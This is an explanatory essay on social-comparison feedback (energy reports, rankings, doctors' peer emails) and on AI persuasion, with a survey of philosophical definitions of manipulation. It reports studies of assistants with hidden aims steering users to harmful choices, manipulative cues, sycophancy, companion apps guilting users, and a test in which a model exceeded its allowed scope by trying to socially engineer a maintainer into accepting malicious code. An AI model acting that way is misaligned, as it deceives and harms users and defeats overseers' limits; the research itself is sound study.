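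A user might order fewer takeaways after an assistant remarks that they spend 40% more than similar people. They may have learned that their spending was unusual and decided, on reflection, that they would rather have the money. Or they may feel judged each time they order. Their bank records would look the same either way, but only in the first case have they gained a reason they can check and reject if it turns out to be bad. Shame can linger even after someone has decided that the comparison was unfair. Whether causing that shame is also manipulative is a further question. Answering it requires knowing why the user's behaviour changed, which trials don't show if they report only the change.

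### What would households pay to stop the letters?

Allcott and Kessler surveyed customers of the New York utility Central Hudson to find out which households gained. About 10,000 of them had received up to four gas reports over the winter of 2014 to 2015. The survey offered seven choices between a cheque alone and a cheque with four more reports. A household that chose $9 with the reports over $10 alone valued them at $1 or more, while one that chose $9 alone over $10 with the reports was giving up $1 to avoid them. Each household received what it had chosen in one of the seven questions, picked by lottery, so it had a reason to answer honestly.

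On average, households valued another winter of reports at about $2.80, according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. One in five would pay at least $9. But 34% preferred not to get the reports even for free, though most of these would have given up no more than a dollar to avoid them. Yet only 16 households, or about one in 600, had cancelled before the second winter.

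Evaluations of these programmes usually count the energy saved as pure gain. But households valued the reports at about $2.10 less than they saved on gas. Allcott and Kessler treat the difference as the burden of saving gas, including money spent on the house, time, colder rooms and unpleasant feelings. Subtracting it reduces the net benefit to society from about $2.87 per household to $0.77. The published version, Allcott and Kessler (2019), concludes that the usual method overstates the benefit by a factor of 3.7. Across all the home energy report programmes launched by January 2017, the overstatement might come to $620 million.

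On this estimate, the reports still did a little good. In the 2016 draft, the benefit of lower pollution roughly equalled the utility's lost revenue, so the result depended almost entirely on whether people valued the reports at more than the $2.22 it cost to send them.

The survey doesn't measure how much of the $2.10 cost comes from shame, but it offers some clues. Randomly chosen copies of the survey reminded people that the reports compared them with their neighbours. This lowered the average value by $0.69, a difference that chance alone would produce about 8% of the time. A reminder about the environment made no significant difference. Heavy users were more likely than others to say the reports made them feel guilty or pressured, and less likely to say they felt proud or inspired.

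But in the phone survey, 49% said they would like the reports less without the neighbour comparison, and only 11% said they would like them more. Most people (63%) felt neither proud nor guilty. Those who felt guilty valued the reports slightly more, apparently because they expected to save more. So shame is probably a real harm for a minority of households, and for many others the comparison is what makes the letter interesting.

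These estimates are based on the 24.5% of households that answered. Allcott and Kessler calculated in their draft that if the other households placed no value on the reports, the programme would lose $1.73 per household, though they thought this assumption was far too harsh.

The method itself also has a problem. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) point out in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* that choices are an unreliable guide to welfare when choosing itself makes people feel guilty, proud or anxious. Someone might keep the energy reports because turning them down would feel irresponsible, and the survey would count that person as satisfied even though they would have been happier if the reports had never come.

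### Shame and pride in public

Unlike a private energy report, a published ranking lets other people see how someone performed. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) estimated the monetary value of this visibility through experiments on exercise and charity. They asked people what they would pay for public recognition, or to avoid it, at each level of performance they might reach, a method Lim later adapted. Because the answers cover both good and bad results, the researchers can trace how pride turns into shame as performance falls.

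Public recognition made people do more in every experiment, but it made high performers feel better and low performers feel worse. *Replication Report* checked the part of this research that used paid tasks and reproduced the original results from the data.

The inequality matters because someone is always below average. If people lose as much from being a given amount below average as others gain from being the same amount above it, pride and shame cancel out across the group. Publishing the results is then worthwhile only if the change in behaviour is worthwhile, and the people at the bottom bear the shame.

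### A comparison or a meter in the shower

Other methods can change behaviour more than comparison does. In *Differences in How and Why Social Comparison and Real-Time Feedback Impact Resource Use*, Andor, Goette and colleagues (2023) describe a field experiment on showers with about 1,000 people. Reports comparing people with others cut the water used per shower by 9.4%. Real-time feedback on their own use cut it by 28.8%, and the two together cut it by 35.0%. The researchers describe the comparison as motivating people to save and the real-time feedback as making it easier.

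The combined result supports that description. Among people with real-time feedback, adding the comparison cut the remaining water use by nearly 9%, almost as much as it did alone. If the comparison worked only by drawing attention to the shower, it should have had little effect on people who already had live feedback. In the Singapore residences, however, the ranking poster saved almost nothing in bathrooms with coloured lights. It isn't clear why the two experiments differ.

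The participants also said what they would pay for each kind of feedback, before trying it and again after a month. They valued both kinds highly, but real-time feedback significantly more than comparison alone. Their valuations did not change over the month, so they seem to have known in advance how much they would like the feedback. By this measure, both kinds left people better off. This result is more favorable than the one in New York, perhaps because people who take part in a study of their showers are keener on feedback than customers who receive an unsolicited letter.

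### Doctors who felt worse

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a hospital system in Los Angeles. Reiff, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *When peer comparison information harms physician well-being*, randomly assigned the clinics of 199 primary care doctors to three groups for five months from November 2019. Each doctor got a monthly email with their own score for preventive care, such as making sure patients had routine screenings. In two groups, the email also listed the top 25 doctors and showed each recipient where they stood. In one of those two, clinic leaders also received training in how to support their doctors.

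The comparison did not significantly increase the share of recommended tests that doctors ordered. But doctors who got it without the leadership training became less satisfied with their jobs (a standardised effect of 0.42) and more burned out (0.64) than those who saw only their own score. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few doctors, and the increase in burnout was only just statistically significant. Four months after the emails stopped, job satisfaction was still lower, but the difference in burnout was no longer clear.

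Doctors who got the comparison felt less supported by their department's leaders, which seems to explain the harm better than shame about a low rank does. If shame were the cause, the doctors with the lowest scores should have suffered most, and Reiff and colleagues found no sign of this. Some doctors objected to the ranking itself, and others to a single score standing for the quality of their work. One wrote that top doctors are "defined by so much more" than their score.

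Training the leaders largely prevented the harm. Doctors in clinics with trained leaders got the same rankings, but their satisfaction and burnout did not differ significantly from those of doctors who saw only their own scores. This fits the idea that doctors read the rankings as a sign of how their employer saw them, though the researchers explored that explanation only after seeing the results.

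A year later, the researchers showed the doctors a sample email and asked whether the department should resume the emails. Of the 150 who answered, 54% said no, including 68% of those who had received the comparison without the leadership training.

The harm may not carry over to a budgeting assistant that people choose for themselves, since no boss is involved. It could easily carry over to an assistant that an employer provides, because workers might feel that comparisons with their colleagues come from management.

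### Who should get a comparison?

Since some people enjoy a comparison and others would pay to avoid it, sending it only to those who want it should do more good. Asking people by post to sign up works badly. When Opower marketed free reports to 250,000 customers in Ohio, only 1.5% signed up, far below the share who valued them in New York. Allcott and Kessler instead propose using household data to predict who would benefit and sending reports to those homes. They estimate that this would double the welfare gain.

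Timing can help too. Lim estimates that giving the comparison to most workers before the task, but to the stressed 15% only afterwards, would raise welfare by up to 48% compared with giving it to everyone at the same time. Output would not fall, because those workers did not work harder when they heard the comparison before the task.

An assistant can ask a user during a conversation whether they want to know how they compare with others. This avoids most of the inertia that defeated the sign-up campaign in Ohio. But the answer would have the problem Bernheim and colleagues describe, because a user who has just asked for help with overspending may feel they ought to say yes.

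## How well do AI systems influence people, and does comparison add anything?

In experiments, AI systems change people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do, and assistants with a hidden aim can steer people towards worse choices. Researchers know much less about whether social comparison adds to this influence. In the largest relevant experiments, AI systems persuaded people better with plain facts than by telling them that others agreed. There appears to be no large field trial in which an AI assistant tells a randomly chosen group of users how they compare with other people.

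### What an assistant can do that a letter cannot

An assistant with enough data can search for a reference group that gives a striking result. Suppose a user spends a typical amount on takeaway food, and the assistant can choose from 20 plausible groups, such as people of the same age, income or postcode. If the groups' averages vary around the user's spending with a standard deviation of 15%, the lowest of the 20 will typically be about 28% below it. The assistant can then truthfully say "you spend 39% more than people like you". It could also use the group with the highest average and congratulate the user on spending 22% less. A user who checked either figure would not learn how the assistant had chosen the group.

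An assistant can also choose when to make a comparison. A letter about takeaway food might arrive on a Tuesday morning, but an assistant can bring up the comparison when the user asks which restaurants are open. If the user objects that they work nights, it can compare them with other night workers instead, and next month it can remember which group the user took seriously. If it has no data, it can invent a figure.

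Users may be less inclined to argue with an AI assistant than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant thought. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed, so they may have seen little point in arguing back. A user who doubts an assistant's comparison might likewise not bother to challenge it.

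**Choosing who gets the message**

The nearest precedent for an assistant that adapts to each user is the targeting of home energy reports, which Allcott and Kessler proposed. Knittel and Stolper (2021), in *Machine Learning about Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, used machine learning on data from a randomised trial to predict how each household would respond to the reports. Past electricity use and home value were the best predictors, and choosing recipients by these predictions raised the estimated net benefit.

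This gain comes from choosing which households get a standard letter. The experiments on AI persuasion suggest that tailoring the wording to each person adds much less.

### Against canvassers and champion debaters

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. The models were told to persuade participants of a particular position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

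Talking to the AI changed opinions more than reading what it had written. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. The published figures imply that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. These are changes in what people say they believe, so they can't be compared directly with the savings from energy letters.

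*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI with expert human persuaders, including professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The humans could choose their issues and research them in advance, practised for hours, and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems still did better, by about 5 points according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026).

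The experts then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. They still lost under normal conditions, but could tie with the AI when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and human-length messages. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes mainly from producing a lot of relevant information quickly, not from understanding human weaknesses better.

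In the last experiment, which measured behaviour, the AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. This is the best evidence here that a conversation with an AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think, although people who have joined a study may be easier to persuade than people who haven't.

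Several writers doubt that these abilities have had much effect outside experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI were superhumanly persuasive in practice, political campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible results, and that there is no evidence of this. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks AI probably does not persuade better than professionals outside the lab, but adds that its current abilities are surprisingly hard to measure. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes the ability to persuade from real-world influence, which may be harder to achieve. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, since a campaign that used AI successfully would have little reason to publish a controlled trial.

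AI systems have at least tried to influence people. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary of two years of work by a British government body, describes a cybersecurity test in which a model went beyond what the testers had allowed. To solve the challenge, it used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

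The main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably getting people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that few people may choose to sit through long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI unless they are paid. A budgeting assistant has less of this problem because the user has already started the conversation and wants advice. It also has the user's bank records, so it can talk about the user's own life, which political arguments often don't address.

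### Do norms persuade better than facts?

The 2025 experiments tested appeals to what other people think, among other strategies. For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight instructions for the model. One was only to be as persuasive as possible. The "norms" instruction was to show that other people agreed with the position, especially people important or similar to the participant. Others were to present a lot of facts and evidence, to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing.

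The instruction to use facts did best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. No other strategy, including norms, added more than 1.37 points to the basic instruction, and some made the model less persuasive.

This is evidence against the idea that assistants should appeal to what others think, but only indirect evidence about peer-comparison feedback. The norms instruction concerned other people's political opinions and did not give participants a figure of their own to compare with a group's. The models may also have had few good statistics about who agreed with a given policy, which would have left them making vague claims that many people did.

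A comparison is also a checkable claim, like the facts that were so persuasive in the experiments. If facts persuade because people learn from them, a true comparison might persuade for the same reason, even without pressure to fit in.

The researchers attribute the success of facts to the number of checkable claims the models made. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its plausible range was 0.05 to 0.99 because there were so few instructions to compare. Instructions that produce more claims may also change the tone of the conversation, so counting claims can't prove that the claims themselves persuaded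 people.

**Personal details added little.** The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in later experiments also their age, education, party and other details. This made the models 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Other experiments have found larger gains from matching messages to a person's psychological profile, so the question isn't settled. Personal details also play a different role in a comparison. An assistant can't make the takeaway comparison without knowing what the user spends, whereas knowing someone's age may not help much in an argument about immigration.

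**The most persuasive models were less accurate.** Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

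The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its persuasiveness fell by 0.73 points, which could be due to chance. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. An invented statistic may therefore persuade no better than a real one, but inventing things didn't clearly make the model less persuasive either.

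Requiring accuracy matters more when an AI is arguing for something false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that instructing a model to use only accurate information weakened its ability to spread false beliefs. The same rule would stop an assistant from falsely telling a frugal user that they spend 40% more than everyone else, but it would not prevent the search through 20 reference groups, because those figures are all accurate.

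### Assistants with a hidden aim

In the political experiments, the AI argued openly for a position. An assistant might instead pretend to give neutral advice while promoting something that benefits another party. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 233 people. Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful fitness tracker might exceed the budget, or be cheap to buy but require a subscription.

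Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Each person talked to one of three randomly assigned assistants: a neutral one, one with a hidden aim of promoting a particular harmful option, or one with the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option, purchases | Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems | Participants who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, purchases |
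|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% |

The list of tactics did not increase harmful choices, but it did shift people's ratings further in the purchase scenarios. It also seems to have made the assistant's manipulation easier to notice, at least in those scenarios. Even so, more than three-quarters of the people who got a manipulative assistant called it helpful.

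Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim alone is enough to influence people, without sophisticated techniques. But the instructions for their "simple" assistant awarded it 100 points for steering the user to the target option, gave it the user's personality scores and told it to consider the vulnerabilities that went with them. The experiment therefore shows that a capable model doesn't need a list of tactics once somebody has told it to exploit weaknesses, but it doesn't show what a model would do with a milder commercial goal.

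The size of the effect is also uncertain. The choices were hypothetical and the products had no brand names, so participants had little to go on except the descriptions and the assistant. The paper also gives two different rates for purchases with the neutral assistant, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results. The gap between the neutral and manipulative assistants is large with either figure.

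A much larger Google DeepMind experiment comes closer to testing a milder instruction. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. The researchers told the model not to deceive people or make up facts in half of these conversations, and to use manipulative cues in the other half. These cues included pressure to conform to a group, guilt, fear and false urgency.

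On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, and the manipulative cues made no detectable difference. On investments, the cues strengthened the beliefs of people who already leaned toward the model's position, but did not significantly increase the number who changed sides or who staked part of a bonus on their choice. On supplements, the cues did make more people change sides, and the model without the cues strengthened existing preferences less than the cards did.

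Telling a model to manipulate people made it more effective on some measures but not on others. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India also responded differently from people in the UK or the United States, so an assistant tested in London might have quite a different effect on users in Delhi.

Another language model searched the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the hidden goal. Appeals to fear, attacks on an opposing group and appeals to guilt were the most common, and all were more common than conformity pressure. More frequent cues did not reliably coincide with more changed minds. A developer that counts such cues in a model's replies may therefore learn little about how much the model influences people.

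Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, reached a similar conclusion with more everyday requests. They had 1,035 people ask an assistant for advice on subjects such as investing, loneliness and data privacy. Some assistants had a harmful hidden aim, such as promoting risky investments, while others had a benevolent one or none. PUPPET, the study's list of manipulative tactics, includes two that appeal to what other people think or do. A "peer threat" implies that others will look down on the user for refusing, or that the user will be left behind. A "bandwagon" appeal presents an option as popular.

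People's ratings of a relevant belief changed by an average of 15.7 points out of 100. This is a weak sign of influence because it counts movement in either direction, and some people will move a slider by several points just because they are answering for the second time. The standardised effect was only about 0.15, which implies a net movement of roughly 3 points, and even that figure combines assistants that were pushing people in different directions. People whose assistant had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief, which is better evidence of influence.

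Shen and colleagues ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation on the conversations. The manipulative tactics these methods found barely predicted how far the person's belief had moved. A general rating of how persuasive the assistant was predicted it slightly better, with a correlation of 0.14. People also find tactics hard to identify. Two trained annotators chose the same label for only 55% of the replies they both read.

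The main analysis compares whole conversations, so it can't isolate the effect of a peer threat. The researchers also didn't check whether the changes lasted beyond the session.

### An experiment on social proof

*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), by Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, reports a separate result for social proof, which means presenting something as the choice of most people. The researchers gave 120 people twelve tasks with advice from a language model. Some of the advice was neutral, and the rest cited experts, created urgency, appealed to the common good or said that most people agreed. The researchers scored the reactions on a "behavioural vulnerability index" from 0 to 1. Neutral advice scored 0.22, social proof scored 0.49, and citing experts scored highest, at 0.58.

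If these figures meant what they seem to, social proof would have a large effect. There are several reasons to doubt it.

The participants came from academic mailing lists and professional online communities. Their average age was under 29, about a third had a background in computer science, and all had used conversational AI. They might be harder to influence than most people, or better able to guess what the researchers were looking for.

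The index is hard to interpret. It combines how often people followed the advice, how emotional their comments were and how their trust in AI changed, but the paper doesn't give the weight of each. As the formula is written, losing trust makes a person count as more vulnerable. Someone who noticed the manipulation, rejected the advice and trusted the AI less could therefore score higher than someone who noticed nothing. Readers also can't tell from the difference between 0.22 and 0.49 how many more people followed the advice.

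The statistics also contain errors. The paper reports a test statistic of *F*(4, 476) = 28.41 and says that the type of advice explained 41% of the relevant variation, a measure called partial eta squared. Anyone can check this, because the measure follows from the other numbers:

(28.41 × 4) / (28.41 × 4 + 476) = 0.19

So the share is 19%, less than half what the paper claims. The paper also gives the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. For every kind of manipulation, the average index rises by 0.16 or 0.17 with each step up in strength, which is remarkably regular for data from 120 people.

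Asif and colleagues also report that the effects persisted for a week, with social proof scoring 0.49 on a separate index of persistence and neutral advice scoring 0.32. But every participant had received several kinds of advice in the same session, so it is hard to know which kind caused any lasting effect. The experiment is a reason to test social proof properly, but it isn't good evidence of how well social proof works.

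### How comparison gets into products

An operator, the business that deploys an assistant, can instruct it to compare users with other people, but might also get social pressure without asking for it. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini used manipulative cues in nearly one reply in eleven when it was given only a goal and instructions not to deceive. An operator that tells an assistant to "increase sign-ups to the premium plan" gives it a similar goal. Language models have also learned from a great deal of advertising and sales writing, in which "most people choose the premium plan" is a standard line, so they can easily produce such lines.

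Training can also have effects that nobody intended. In one of the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive, and the assistant sent that reply. With open models, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for less accurate replies. Similarly, a company that selected replies by whether users kept chatting or clicked a thumbs-up could end up favouring certain comparisons without anyone deciding to.

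An assistant trained to win users' approval will probably make flattering comparisons. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the sycophancy. Even the manipulative assistant in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, which could choose from a list of tactics, used charm and pleasant feelings far more than guilt.

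Sycophancy can change how people think they compare with others even if the chatbot never mentions anyone else. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), people discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. After brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot, people were more likely to see themselves as better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. They also preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought them unbiased. A chatbot company might keep customers by telling them they are doing well, whereas an energy company gains nothing by telling a wasteful household the same.

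Some products explicitly compare users with each other. At the end of 2025, OpenAI offered users a summary called "Your Year with ChatGPT", which told some that they were in the top 1% for messages sent. This made heavy use look like an achievement, which also suited the company. A user who wanted to spend less time with a chatbot might have read the same figure as a warning.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues studied how popular companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, replied when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the app used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting for longer, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The hints usually appeal to a fear of missing something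 from the chatbot, such as a photo or a secret, rather than to social comparison. They become comparison when they are about other people, as in "everyone in your field is doing this", which Shen and colleagues give as an example of a peer threat.

A company can be misled about whether people like a feature if it only counts how often they return. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes studies by the AI Security Institute that followed people over time as they used AI systems designed to seek a relationship with them. People wanted more of the AI's company while enjoying it less, and they became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether regular comparisons have the same effect, but a user who opens a budgeting app every day to see their rank may not like being ranked.

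## What separates manipulation from persuasion?

Philosophers have not agreed on a test that distinguishes manipulation from persuasion. A definition that covers what a con artist does tends to leave out a teenager's nagging, and one broad enough to cover both may also count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, separates three questions: what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified anyway. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence combines the first two questions. Most philosophers avoid that definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). Allen Wood, for example, argues that the word is more useful if it refers to facts about an influence that could then give us reasons to condemn it.

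Most accounts also distinguish manipulation from coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative. Someone who hands over money at gunpoint knows what is happening and why they are doing it.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Its test is whether the person was unaware of the influence and could not easily have become aware of it.

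In one of their examples, a woman loves martinis but worries about gaining weight. Her friends hear that she plans to spend the evening drinking, which she agrees she shouldn't do, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She reads them and doesn't drink. She has learned something relevant and is better off, but she would probably feel manipulated if she found out why her friends had posted the articles.

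Cases where nothing is hidden are harder for this account. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) collects several, including one from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which two colleagues compete for a promotion. One is a recovering alcoholic. The other openly tries to get her to relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of being drunk. She relapses after a stressful event, and he gets the job.

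Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that this isn't manipulation. They say he coerced her if she couldn't resist, and if she could, she made her own decision for bad reasons. But it is awkward to call this coercion when he didn't threaten her. The second half of the reply would also imply that much of what people ordinarily call manipulative, such as open guilt trips, isn't manipulation.

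Another of Klenk's objections doesn't rely on intuitions about cases. Suppose a car seller appeals to a buyer's vanity, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation has to be successfully hidden, the appeal isn't manipulation once the buyer notices it. Whether the seller manipulates people would then depend on how alert buyers are, and the natural remedy would be to train buyers and leave sellers alone. Susser and his co-authors have a partial answer. They call a method a manipulative practice if a reasonable person would expect it to result in manipulation, so the seller can be at fault even when the method fails.

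Whatever the right definition, secrecy seems to matter a lot in practice. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw labels on its messages that named the manipulative tactics and the hidden incentive. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people who saw no labels. The labels also, in effect, warned people not to trust the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from understanding the tactics.

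### Too little reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it were as effective as people think. Sunstein doesn't require the influence to be hidden, partly because it is hard to say what would have to be disclosed. For example, it is unclear whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets would also have to explain the psychology that makes them work.

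Susser and his co-authors think the warning pictures on cigarette packs are not a hidden influence as long as smokers understand roughly why they are there. If alcohol companies had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would have been hidden in the sense that matters for manipulation.

The difficulty with Sunstein's own test is the word "sufficiently". A friend who shouts "Look out!" engages no reflection, and nobody minds. Klenk points out that people often have good reasons to think, feel or act without deliberating. We can't say how much reflection is enough without already knowing which influences are acceptable, which is what the test was supposed to determine. The same problem affects Sunstein's view that manipulation might be justified to stop a kidnapping. If bypassing the kidnapper's reflection is justified, one could say that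 his reflection was sufficiently engaged, so nobody manipulated him.

Sunstein returned to the subject in a 2025 book, *Manipulation*, which opens with a 2012 Facebook experiment. For a week, the company showed some of 689,003 users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words, to see whether the mood of their own posts would change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of it, and thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose.

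### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by making him jealous even though his wife is faithful. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account.

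People can manipulate others with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about recent crashes. The crashes all happened, but hearing about them leads you to give far too much weight to a small risk.

Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whose standards apply. In a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. He sincerely believes that she ought to feel guilty. On Noggle's 1996 version, which uses the influencer's own standards, he isn't manipulating her. Barnhill thinks he may be, because her test is whether that much guilt is really appropriate.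 Noggle's version excuses any salesman who believes his own pitch, but Barnhill's could count an honest adviser as a manipulator for getting something wrong.

Neither version accounts well for nagging. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day until a parent gives in hasn't created any false belief. The parent knows what is going on and correctly expects it to continue.

Nagging fits better with the idea that manipulation is **pressure short of coercion**. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. On this view, influence is manipulative when the influencer attaches an unpleasant but bearable consequence to saying no.

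Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, so pressure can't explain all manipulation, and most people who defend the pressure account say only that pressure is one form of it. The account may also be too broad. A shop that ends its sale on Friday puts pressure on customers, who lose the discount if they wait, but few people would complain if the deadline is real.

Manipulation could be defined as either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Noggle tries to explain this in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and in a 2025 book. In the book, he argues that both work by causing a mistake. Trickery gives people a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets them to act against their better judgement. The parent who buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea fits this description, but the patient may not, since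 keeping the doctor's goodwill could have been worth it.

### Carelessness about reasons

Gorin sees manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Klenk proposes a similar test with two parts. First, a manipulator chooses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something. Second, the manipulator doesn't care whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

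Klenk applies this test to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders to be mindful. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would still have chosen them had they given users no insight into why mindfulness is worthwhile, perhaps because reminders keep people using the app. (Klenk's article accidentally swaps the conditions for manipulative and non-manipulative reminders, but his explanation makes the meaning clear.) The test covers both tricks and pressure, whether or not they are hidden, and it puts the responsibility on the influencer.

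Manipulation is also very common under Klenk's account. A parent who gets a toddler into a coat by making it a game is a manipulator, and so are most people who sell things. Klenk accepts this because he thinks manipulation isn't necessarily bad and that we need a separate theory of when it is wrong. His position is consistent, but it means that calling an advertisement manipulative gives people little reason to object to it.

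He also counts the father in Barnhill's case as careless, which is debatable. If the father thinks his fear is a good reason for his daughter to stay at home, he may be trying hard to make her see it. His fault would then be exaggerating the reason.

### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the five tests to three of these cases. Some of the answers are open to argument.

| Is it manipulation if the test is... | Friends secretly post accurate articles about alcohol | A father openly makes his daughter feel guilty | A colleague openly tempts an alcoholic |
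|---|---|---|---|
| hidden influence? | Yes | No | No |
| too little reflection? | Probably not, since the articles give her something to think about | Probably | Yes |
| trickery? | No | Only if the guilt is excessive, and not by the father's own standards | Yes, since he encourages a desire she has good reason not to act on |
| pressure? | No | Yes | Doubtful, since refusing costs her little |
| carelessness about reasons? | Only if they would have posted anything that worked | Yes, according to Klenk | Yes |

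No case gets the same answer from all five. Some philosophers conclude that searching for a definition is a mistake. Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses, lacking transparency and having unwanted effects, and that an influence can have more or fewer of them with no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature people object to and ask whether it is a problem. This is sensible for new technology, because two people can agree that a chatbot hid its sponsor without first agreeing on what manipulation is.

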